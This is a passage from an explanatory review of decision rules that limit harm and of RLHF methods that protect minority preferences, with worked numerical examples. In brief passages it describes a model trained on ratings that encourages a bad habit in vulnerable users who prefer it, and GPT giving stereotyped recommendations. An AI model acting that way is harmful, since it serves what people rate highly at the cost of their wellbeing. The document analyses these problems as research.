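With 399 people in the calibration set and a limit of 2.5%, the rule treats a new person if no more than 9 flagged people rank at least as high as that person, because (1 + 9)/400 = 2.5%.

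This works because a person whom treatment would harm would fail if treated and succeed if not, so they would be flagged in either arm of the trial. When the new person is added to the 399, only the ten highest-ranked flagged people among these 400 can have a p of 2.5% or less. The new person is equally likely to hold any of the 400 places, so their chance of being one of those ten is at most 10/400, or 2.5%. The limit holds even if the ranking is poor, though a poor ranking wastes the allowance on the wrong people. If the predictions become accurate as data accumulate, the procedure approaches the best rule that the limit allows.

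The guarantee requires that new people come from the same population as the trial participants and that one person's treatment not affect another's outcome. The researchers must also know each participant's chance of treatment. For non-randomized data, Jin and Egami estimate those chances. The guarantee then holds only approximately, in large samples, if the analyst has measured all the relevant traits and at least one of the treatment and outcome models is right. When Jin and Egami deliberately used wrong versions of both models in a simulation, the procedure sometimes exceeded its limit by a moderate amount.

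In simulated randomized trials with 500 to 2,000 participants and a 10% limit on the share of people harmed, the procedure stayed within the limit, while three other methods far exceeded it. The comparison was deliberately severe, because the simulated treatment harmed as many people as was consistent with the observable data, and one of the three methods was not designed to limit harm.

### A test on conversations about conspiracy theories

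Jin and Egami also used data from a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which people who had stated a conspiracy theory they believed talked to a GPT model. The model tried to talk a randomly chosen group out of the theory and had a neutral conversation with the rest. Success meant a belief score below 50 afterwards. A person counted as harmed if their score would have been below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. Jin and Egami set a limit of 2.5% on the share of people harmed and tested their rules on 667 participants whose data had not been used to build them.

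| Rule | People treated | Estimated success rate | Estimated upper bound on share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Conformal, maximizing success | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Conformal, maximizing people treated | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

The upper bounds on the share of people harmed are low largely because they take people's traits into account. Without traits, the bound for treating everyone would be 10%, the success rate after a neutral conversation. The success-maximizing rule mostly treated people with firm beliefs, who rarely changed their minds after a neutral conversation, so treatment could harm few of them.

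The results are weaker evidence that the limit was needed. The 3.9% bound for treating everyone rests on only 10 to 16 flagged people and has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true bound could easily be below 2.5%. The rule also reduced the success rate by 2 points to lower the worst-case share of people harmed by about 1.5 points. If these estimates are right, the conversation would have helped about 23 of the 62 people the rule left out and harmed at most 10.

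The guarantee doesn't apply to each group separately. In a simulation with three groups and a limit of 1%, the success-maximizing version used most of its allowance on the group with the largest gains, which also faced the largest possible harm. Jin and Egami suggest running the procedure within each group that needs protection, using only that group's calibration data. This takes more participants. At a limit of 2.5%, the procedure can't treat anyone in a group with fewer than 39 people in the calibration set, because even with 38 people, 1/(1 + 38) is above 2.5%. Running the procedure by group also protects only groups that can be identified in the data.

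### Limits on other kinds of risk

Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, limit the share of treated people who have a bad outcome, rather than the share harmed by treatment. They reason that a patient who endures the side effects of an aggressive treatment and doesn't recover has suffered for nothing. Unlike the share harmed, the share with a bad outcome depends only on what happens to people under treatment, so a good randomized trial can measure it. The "partial identifiability" in the title means that imperfect data leave this share uncertain, for example when the reasons for choosing a treatment weren't measured or trial volunteers differ from ordinary patients.

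The method learns a set of simple rules from one part of the data and uses the other part to calculate a cautious upper limit on each rule's failure rate. The analyst must state how far hidden factors could distort the odds of treatment, or of joining the trial. In 1,000 simulated data sets, at least 90% of the resulting rules met their limit, as the method guarantees. But when a hidden factor distorted the odds up to twofold and the analyst assumed no distortion, the method failed to control the risk.

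A limit on failures among treated people and a limit on harm can favour opposite groups. In the three-group example, treated people fail 20% of the time in A, 75% in B and 30% in C. If at most 25% of treated people may fail, the best rule treats all of A and C but only 3% of B. Under the limit on harm, however, B has the highest priority, because its members mostly fail due to poor prospects, which treatment improves.

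The same problem affects Ek and Zachariah's test on data from a Tennessee experiment with 4,218 first-grade students in small or regular classes. They counted a test score at or below the median as a failure, so a struggling student who learns more in a small class but stays below the median counts against small classes, even though the class did the student no harm. Their method assigned no students to small classes under strict limits and all of them under loose limits.

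A 2023 method by Li and colleagues limits the share harmed, but it assumes that each person's two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated. This assumption permits more treatment under the same limit, as in the three-group example. Ek and Zachariah object that nobody can verify it. When Jin and Egami deliberately violated the assumption in simulations, the method was one of those that exceeded the limit.

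### Whether unobservable harm should guide decisions

All methods that limit the share harmed assume that it matters whether a gain of 10 points means 10% helped and nobody harmed, or 50% helped and 40% harmed. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that it does, and Scauda and colleagues retell their main example. A treatment lowers the death rate by 28 points in both women and men. It kills no women. Among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. The example becomes easier to check with some assumed figures for everyone else:

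| | Saved | Killed | Survive either way | Die either way | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 0% | 21% | 51% | 21% | 49% |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 0% | 30% | 21% | 49% |

A trial would give identical results for women and men, showing that treatment kills between 0% and 21% of each group. The actual share is 0% for women and 21% for men.

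Mueller and Pearl argue that a doctor who knew the full table would have a reason to hesitate over treating men that doesn't apply to women. Jonathan Richens and colleagues similarly define harm by comparing an action's result with that of a default action, and propose decision rules that penalize it. Such a rule could count a death the treatment causes as w times as bad as a death it fails to prevent. Treating 100 men is then worth 49 − 21w, which is negative if w is above 2.3, so a doctor who sets w at 3 would treat women but not men.

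Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that 28 more men die for every 100 the doctor leaves untreated. A rule that maximizes survival subject to a limit on harm can never save more people than a rule that only maximizes survival, and it will usually save fewer. If the doctor has only the trial data and assumes the worst, he refuses to treat women too. Then 28 more of every 100 women die to avoid a harm that doesn't exist, and nobody could discover the mistake afterwards.

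Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether people have fixed types. Suppose a drug raises everyone's chance of recovery from 50% to 60%, and luck decides who recovers. If a person's luck with the drug is independent of their luck without it, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of people would recover without the drug but not with it. They count as harmed, even though the drug improved their odds. Sarvet and Stensrud contrast this kind of harm with one that an experiment can detect, in which patients with the same relevant traits do worse on average with the treatment than without it. By this second definition, the treatment harms neither women nor men. This definition is also closer to ordinary medical standards, which let a doctor prescribe either of two equally effective treatments even if each would fail some patients whom the other would save. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither definition, though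 they mainly criticize Mueller and Pearl's.

Mueller and Pearl calculate that the treatment kills 21% of men by combining the trial with data on people who chose for themselves. In their example, 70% of men choose the treatment, and 70% survive both among those who choose it and among those who refuse. So 30% of men die when they choose freely, compared with 51% when everyone gets the treatment. A man who would die if treated but survives under his own choice must have refused the treatment, so it would have killed him. At least 51 − 30 = 21% of men are in this group. The upper bound from the trial is also 21%, so the share is exactly 21%.

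But the same data show which men to treat. When every man gets the treatment, 49% survive. The 70% of men who would have chosen it have a 70% survival rate, which accounts for all of that 49% (0.7 × 70%), so the men who would have refused it all die if treated. Someone who cares only about expected survival would therefore ask each man what he wants and follow his answer, which raises survival from 49% to 70%. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under their assumptions, data on people's own choices raise the lower bound on harm exactly when they also make a better treatment rule possible. The argument requires men inside and outside the trial to be alike, and in real data the lower and upper bounds on harm are rarely equal.

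Mueller and Pearl objected to leaving individual counterfactuals out of such decisions. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) replied that the two ways of analysing harm always agree, so people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. In the example, neither side should want to treat all men or no men once it knows what the men would choose.

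The disagreement remains when the only data come from a trial, no further trait can be recorded, and the decision-maker gives extra weight to harm. If the outcome is death, Sarvet and Stensrud have the stronger case, because limiting the share of people harmed leads to more deaths on average and nobody can confirm that the limit protected anyone. A high upper bound on that share is still a good reason to look for a trait that separates the people helped from the people harmed before treating everyone. The risk of harm can also decide between options with the same average outcome. Scauda and colleagues argue that if there isn't enough treatment for everyone in Mueller and Pearl's example, women should get it first. The same number of people survive either way, but the doctor would need evidence beyond the trial to know that women are at less risk.

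## Training language models on the preferences of unequal groups

A treatment rule can give different people different interventions, but developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually train one language model for everyone. They pool the judgements of people who may want opposite things, which can improve the model's answers on average while making them worse for a minority. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to protect minorities during training. Most have worked in small experiments, but they are designed to satisfy what a group says it prefers, which is not always good for it.

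### One reward model for everyone

RLHF starts with comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), by assuming that raters pick answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

In the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The formula doesn't depend on who the rater is.

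Suppose that 80% of raters want A and 20% want B, and that everyone picks the answer they want 90% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to that data scores A ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 points above B. A reward model fitted to either group alone would score that group's preferred answer ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 points above the other.

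*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds generally. A single reward model reproduces the groups' preferences weighted by their shares of the data. The paper also proves a lower bound on the model's error for each group. The bound is proportional to one minus the group's share, so in this example it is four times as large for the minority as for the majority.

In the next stage, the developer trains the language model to

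maximize E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model's distribution of answers and π_ref is its distribution before this training. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The optimal π multiplies each answer's probability under π_ref by e^(r(y)/λ) and rescales. If the model gave A and B equally often before training and λ is 0.25, A becomes e^(1.05/0.25) ≈ 66 times as likely as B, and the model gives it 98.5% of the time.

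Training raises the overall share of people who get the answer they want from 50% to 79%. For the minority, the share falls from 50% to 1.5%, which leaves them worse off by their own preferences.

### Preferences as heterogeneous effects

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this in terms of causal inference. The treatment is the prompt with its two answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each rater has a potential choice for every pair, but developers observe only a few of these choices. In the example, a reward model that ignores the rater estimates only the average outcome, a 74% preference for A, and not the conditional averages of 90% for the majority and 10% for the minority.

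The usual assumptions about observational data also apply, and one of them, unconfoundedness, can fail if raters write their own prompts, as chatbot users do. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialist topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model fitted to their choices may learn to reward jargon in general, although the experts liked it because of their training, and then favour it when a layperson asks about an illness. Randomly assigning prompts to raters would remove this bias, though not the disagreement between raters.

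Overlap is hard to achieve because almost every piece of text is unique. Reward models have to generalize from features such as tone and length, and they can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. If all the answers about professional topics are formal, the data do not show whether anyone would prefer an informal one.

### Worst-group training

Instead of minimizing the average loss, a developer can minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If L_g(θ) is the loss for group g of a model with parameters θ, this worst-group objective is

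min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

It has the same solution as minimizing Σ α_g L_g(θ) while an opponent chooses the weights α_g, which must be non-negative and add up to 1, to make the sum as large as possible. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which researchers applied to image recognition before RLHF, solves the problem by alternating two steps:

α_g ← α_g · exp(η · L_g(θ)), then rescale the weights to add up to 1;

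θ ← θ − s · Σ α_g ∇L_g(θ).

The first step gives more weight to groups with high losses, at a speed set by η. The second moves the model in the direction that most reduces the weighted loss, with step size s.

In the 80/20 example, a group's loss is the average of −ln(the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked). The pooled reward model has a loss of 0.41 for the majority and 1.24 for the minority. Starting from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with η = 0.5, the first update gives

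0.8 × e^(0.5 × 0.41) = 0.98 and 0.2 × e^(0.5 × 1.24) = 0.37,

which rescale to 0.72 and 0.28. Refitting the reward model with these weights lowers its predicted preference for A from 74% to 68%. Further rounds continue until the weights are equal, the prediction is 50%, and both groups have a loss of 0.69.

| Training | Majority who get the answer they want | Minority who do | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
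| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled reward model | 98.5% | 1.5% | 79% |
| Worst-group objective | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate answers for known groups | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Worst-group training protects the minority here, but it eliminates everything the majority would have gained. This is the most extreme case, because the two groups want exactly opposite things and the model cannot distinguish between them.

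An update can also harm a group that is not the worst off. If an update lowers one group's score from 9 to 7 while another group stays at 6, the lowest score is still 6, so the worst-group objective does not change.

### Two methods from 2024

MaxMin-RLHF brought the worst-group objective into RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward model r_u for each group u and train the language model to

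maximize the minimum over u of E[r_u(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If nobody has recorded the raters' groups, an expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between guessing each rater's group and refitting the reward models.

In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. Most simulated raters wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about sentiment. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write very positive reviews but not to keep them short. MaxMin-RLHF did better, both in this experiment and with Tulu2-7B, a larger model. The film review test was easier than the 80/20 example because a review can be both positive and short.

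The method can misidentify the worst-off group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 points to every score in one group's reward model would leave all its predictions unchanged, but that group would probably never again count as the worst off. Developers therefore need a common reference point. They could measure each group's gain over its previous model, which would also bring the objective closer to preventing harm.

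*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the group DRO updates to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each step uses one randomly drawn comparison. Small groups are drawn less often, so the method divides the loss by the group's share of the data. For a group with 20% of the data, this multiplies the loss by five.

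Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups. The worst-group objective then matters mainly when some groups have less data or preferences that are harder to learn. On survey data about global opinions, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and made losses more equal between groups. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and also explore a compromise between optimizing for the worst group and optimizing for the average.

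### When the minority supplies little data

Raising a group's weight does not give the developer more information about what that group wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with different minority shares. As the minority shrank, models trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that suited it less and less. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

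MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, and each model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 20% minority supplies 2,000 and a 2% minority supplies 200, so the error is about 3.2 times as large for the 2% minority. The language model is then trained to maximize a poor estimate of what that group wants.

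SharedRep-RLHF assumes that groups care about many of the same features of an answer but weight them differently. It writes the parameters of group u's reward model as

θ_u = B · w_u,

where the matrix B describes the shared features and w_u is a short list of weights. Everyone's data help to estimate B, so a small group's data have to determine only a few numbers. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, SharedRep-RLHF served minorities better than MaxMin-RLHF, with win rates up to 20% higher. The advantage should be smallest for a minority that cares about something nobody else does. If groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

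### Gains for the minority without losses for others

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) aim instead for a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and none loses. They first train a separate reward model for each group. They then train a single model to match both the raters' choices and the score difference that the reward model for each rater's group gives for each comparison. Developers need group labels only for training, because the final model uses the user's identity and history instead.

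The table shows how often reward models predicted users' choices correctly on two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. P-RLHF is an earlier personalized method, and reweighting gives more weight to minority data.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
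| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

For minority users in DSP, the ordinary model usually ranked the answer they rejected above the one they chose. Its accuracy for them was 31.5%, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. PAFO more than doubled that accuracy, while the majority's accuracy fell by only 0.04 points. Reweighting achieved most of the same gain for the minority, but on DSP it lowered the majority's accuracy by 2.4 points.

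Three other methods from 2026 change how training weights or normalizes the groups.

**P-GRPO** modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one relative to the others. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead compare each answer's reward R with the history of users who have similar preferences:

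advantage = (R − μ_p) / σ_p,

where μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of past rewards for preference group p. If a group that is hard to please has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a reward of 0.4 counts as a clear success. In a test that asked a model to choose the next film a user would watch from four candidates, accuracy was 65.8% with P-GRPO and 63.8% with GRPO. This is an average over users, so it doesn't show whether the less common groups gained.

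*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) keeps each group's preference data private by having the groups score the model's answers themselves and return only the scores. It gives group g a weight proportional to exp((1 − h_g) / 0.1), where h_g is a running average of the group's past rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Two groups with averages of 0.6 and 0.4 get weights of 12% and 88%, whereas a strict worst-group rule would give the first group no weight. On two opinion surveys, APPA improved the worst group's result by up to 28% compared with averaging the groups' rewards. In most tests it also had a better overall result than maximizing the minimum reward. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and another model predicted the groups' opinions from survey data.

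**PA-RLHF** sorts raters into clusters and fits a separate reward model to each. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9% and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They used 60 simulated raters and did not train a language model. They call one group the majority, but all three had 20 raters, so the experiment shows the harm from pooling conflicting preferences, not the effect of being outnumbered. The test set had only about 80 comparisons per group, so the narrowing of the gap is uncertain, but the gain in accuracy is too large to be chance.

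### How far averaging falls short

Supporters of ordinary RLHF could accept that it fails some minorities and still defend it as the best way to serve people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, questioned even that. They assume that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a higher β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is

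(highest average utility any permitted model could reach) / (average utility the method reaches),

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect.

Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons poorly reflect how much people care. In an example with β = 5, a 20% minority values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the majority values B at 0.12 and A at 0. The minority picks A 99% of the time. The majority hardly cares but still picks B 65% of the time, so B wins about 52% of all comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.096, so a model that gives the more popular answer provides less than half the utility it could.

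Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a distribution of answers that no other permitted distribution beats in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF can do much worse when the KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, with a distortion that grows exponentially with β.

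Their proof uses three answers, and the numbers here are chosen to illustrate it, again with β = 5:

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose nearly all comparisons involve C, but the model being trained almost never produces C and the KL penalty stops it from learning to, so its outputs are almost all A or B. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, because a few raters strongly prefer it, and A wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores B higher, and training moves the language model towards B, even though B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19. Pooling harms the majority in this case. A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons, but raters almost never see that pair.

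The example depends on a large mismatch between the distribution of answers people compare and the distribution of answers the model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without one. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, studies a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. It proves that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch. When the two distributions are the same, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Otherwise, in a representative case, it grows roughly in proportion to β · B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. A thousandfold mismatch gives a B of only about 7. A plain-language summary of the paper concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

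The reply is convincing when raters compare answers from the same model that the developer then trains, which is the standard procedure. It is less convincing when developers reuse comparisons collected with other models.

Both papers judge a method by its average, so neither is about protecting minorities. In the first 80/20 example, if both groups care equally strongly, giving everyone A is the best single policy and has a distortion of 1, even though it makes the minority worse off. RLHF can be "a decent utilitarian aligner", in the words of the paper's subtitle, and still harm a subgroup. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead traces the loss to individual participants or groups and treats limiting harm as one objective a developer might choose. Its main example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to misstate their preferences is random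 dictatorship, which follows the ranking of one participant chosen at random. In the 80/20 example, this would give the minority its preferred answer 20% of the time.

### Guarantees for every named group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the best possible distortion bound from the whole population to each group in a list. Its method, GLHF, varies its answers according to the groups a user belongs to. Training separately for each group would work if the groups didn't overlap, but a user may be both a nurse and a teenager, and training separately for every combination of groups would leave many combinations with very little data. GLHF instead keeps a distribution of answers for each group, combines the distributions of a user's groups to answer that user, and updates them after each comparison.

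The guarantee is better when members of a group agree. If almost all of them share a favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. With GLHF, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, meaning it got 93% of the utility that the best single policy for that group would have provided. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28 and got 78%. GLHF had lower distortion in every group they evaluated.

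The theoretical guarantee requires far more data than most groups could supply. With four possible answers, ten groups and randomly chosen pairs of answers, the published formula requires about 470,000 comparisons from a group's members. That many would ensure, with 95% confidence, that no single policy would beat GLHF's answers within the group by more than 55% to 45%. A group that makes up 2% of users would reach that number only after users had made 23 million comparisons in total, all about one prompt. The formula covers the worst case, so GLHF may need much less data in practice. GLHF also requires the developer to know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use.

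### Full personalization and its costs

If the best answer depends on the user, a developer could learn each person's preferences instead of averaging them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for this approach. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, pooled training makes the model direct with everyone. Personalization would serve the 40% without making the 60% worse off, which Gârbacea calls a Pareto improvement. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, personalized models have outperformed others by 15% to 30%. To limit manipulation and filter bubbles, Gârbacea would apply the same safety rules to everyone and personalize only within them.

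The Pareto improvement is possible, but not every method achieves it. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO, a personalized method. On Personal-LLM, it raised accuracy for the majority from 87.9% to 88.8% but lowered it for the minority from 56.7% to 34.0%. Another personalized method, VPL, was less accurate than ordinary training for both groups on both datasets. Personalized reward models still learn from pooled data, in which examples of common preferences are more numerous and more consistent.

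*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if personalization eventually worked perfectly. A chatbot's defaults suit the majority, so people with other preferences have to correct it, often after it has given them answers they find harmful. They may also have to reveal sensitive facts about themselves to get the service others get without asking. Cha describes a "personalization double bind" in which people who refuse personalization get the majority's defaults, while people who accept it risk answers based on stereotypes. In one study Cha cites, GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users whose names are associated with Black people.

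Cha's paper is an argument and doesn't measure these burdens, but the 80/20 example gives a rough idea of the labour. Suppose the chatbot models both groups and at first treats a new user as a member of the majority. A minority user is nine times as likely as a majority user to choose B. With a 20% minority, one choice of B raises the probability that the user belongs to it from 20% to 69%. With a 2% minority, it takes two such choices to make membership more likely than not, and with a 0.2% minority, three. Majority users need to do nothing, so the labour is unequal, but it is small in this idealized case.

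The burden grows if people choose less consistently. If everyone picks the answer they want only 60% of the time, a user in a 20% minority must choose B four more times than A, and a user in a 2% minority must choose it ten more times. If the chatbot has never learned that a preference exists, there may be no fixed number of corrections that is enough. The burden also depends on the mistake. Correcting advice that makes wrong assumptions about a disability or an abusive family is much harder on the user than correcting an answer's length twice.

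Developers could reduce the labour by asking new users only a question or two. They could reduce the loss of privacy by making the answers optional and explaining what each is likely to improve, as Joren and colleagues proposed for patients. This would help most with simple matters such as length or technical detail. A fixed list of questions would be less useful for deciding what is harmful because, as Cha points out, people in the same demographic group disagree about this and may change their minds.

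### Preferences are not outcomes

All these methods aim to give groups what they say or show they prefer. This is reasonable for preferences about coffee or the length of an answer, but it can be dangerous when people prefer something that harms them, as the simulated vulnerable users did in the experiment on chatbot feedback.

Worst-group training can make this problem worse. In the invented ratings used to explain that experiment, ordinary users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement of a bad habit 2, while vulnerable users, 2% of the total, rate them 4 and 9. A model that maximizes the average rating but can't tell users apart gives everyone honest advice. Vulnerable users then have the lowest rating, so worst-group training raises it by making the model encourage the habit some of the time. If it does so a fraction e of the time, ordinary users' average rating is 8 − 6e and vulnerable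 users' is 4 + 5e. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at e = 4/11, so the model would encourage the bad habit about 36% of the time with everyone.

The experiments on worst-group and personalized training measured how well models matched comparisons, survey answers, film choices or coffee ratings. None tracked whether people ended up better off. The mathematics would work equally well with other outcomes. A company training an AI tutor could use each group's exam results in the worst-group objective, or require that no group do worse than it did with the previous tutor, much as the fair-use conditions do for clinical predictions. But these outcomes arrive slowly, and a company would need many more users to detect a change in them than to collect ratings.

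### Missing and mistaken group labels

Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to. Suppose that in the 80/20 example, where everyone picks the answer they want 90% of the time, the labels are wrong for a random 20% of raters. The "minority" label then covers 16% of all raters correctly and another 16% by mistake. Half of the people with the label want A, so the group appears to have no preference. Errors do more damage when the minority is smaller:

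| True minority | Labels wrong | Labelled minority who really belong to it | Their apparent preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 10% | 69% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 10% | 16% | 22% |

In the last row, a developer who carefully protected the labelled minority would give it A, the answer the real minority doesn't want.

Clustering raters by their choices doesn't require group labels, but it can put raters in the wrong groups. Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters scored 0.44 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match with the true groups and 0 is the level expected by chance. The raters were simulated and programmed to want short, detailed or technical answers, so real people would probably be harder to sort.

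A cluster may also consist of careless raters who choose at random. No model can get the average loss for such a group below 0.69, while the loss for raters who choose consistently 90% of the time can fall to 0.33. Worst-group training would keep shifting weight to the careless raters, whose choices the model cannot learn to predict, as long as it predicted everyone else's choices better than chance.

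Even accurate group labels can fail if they are unrelated to preferences. If a developer labels raters by country and every country has the same 80/20 split, all the groups have the same loss, so worst-group training gives the same result as pooling all the raters and still disadvantages the minority in each country.

Repeated comparisons can reveal such a split without any labels. In the example, two raters chosen at random agree on A or B 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). A rater asked twice about similar pairs makes the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The difference shows that raters have different preferences and aren't just choosing inconsistently. A developer who collects only one comparison from each rater can't distinguish these two causes of disagreement.
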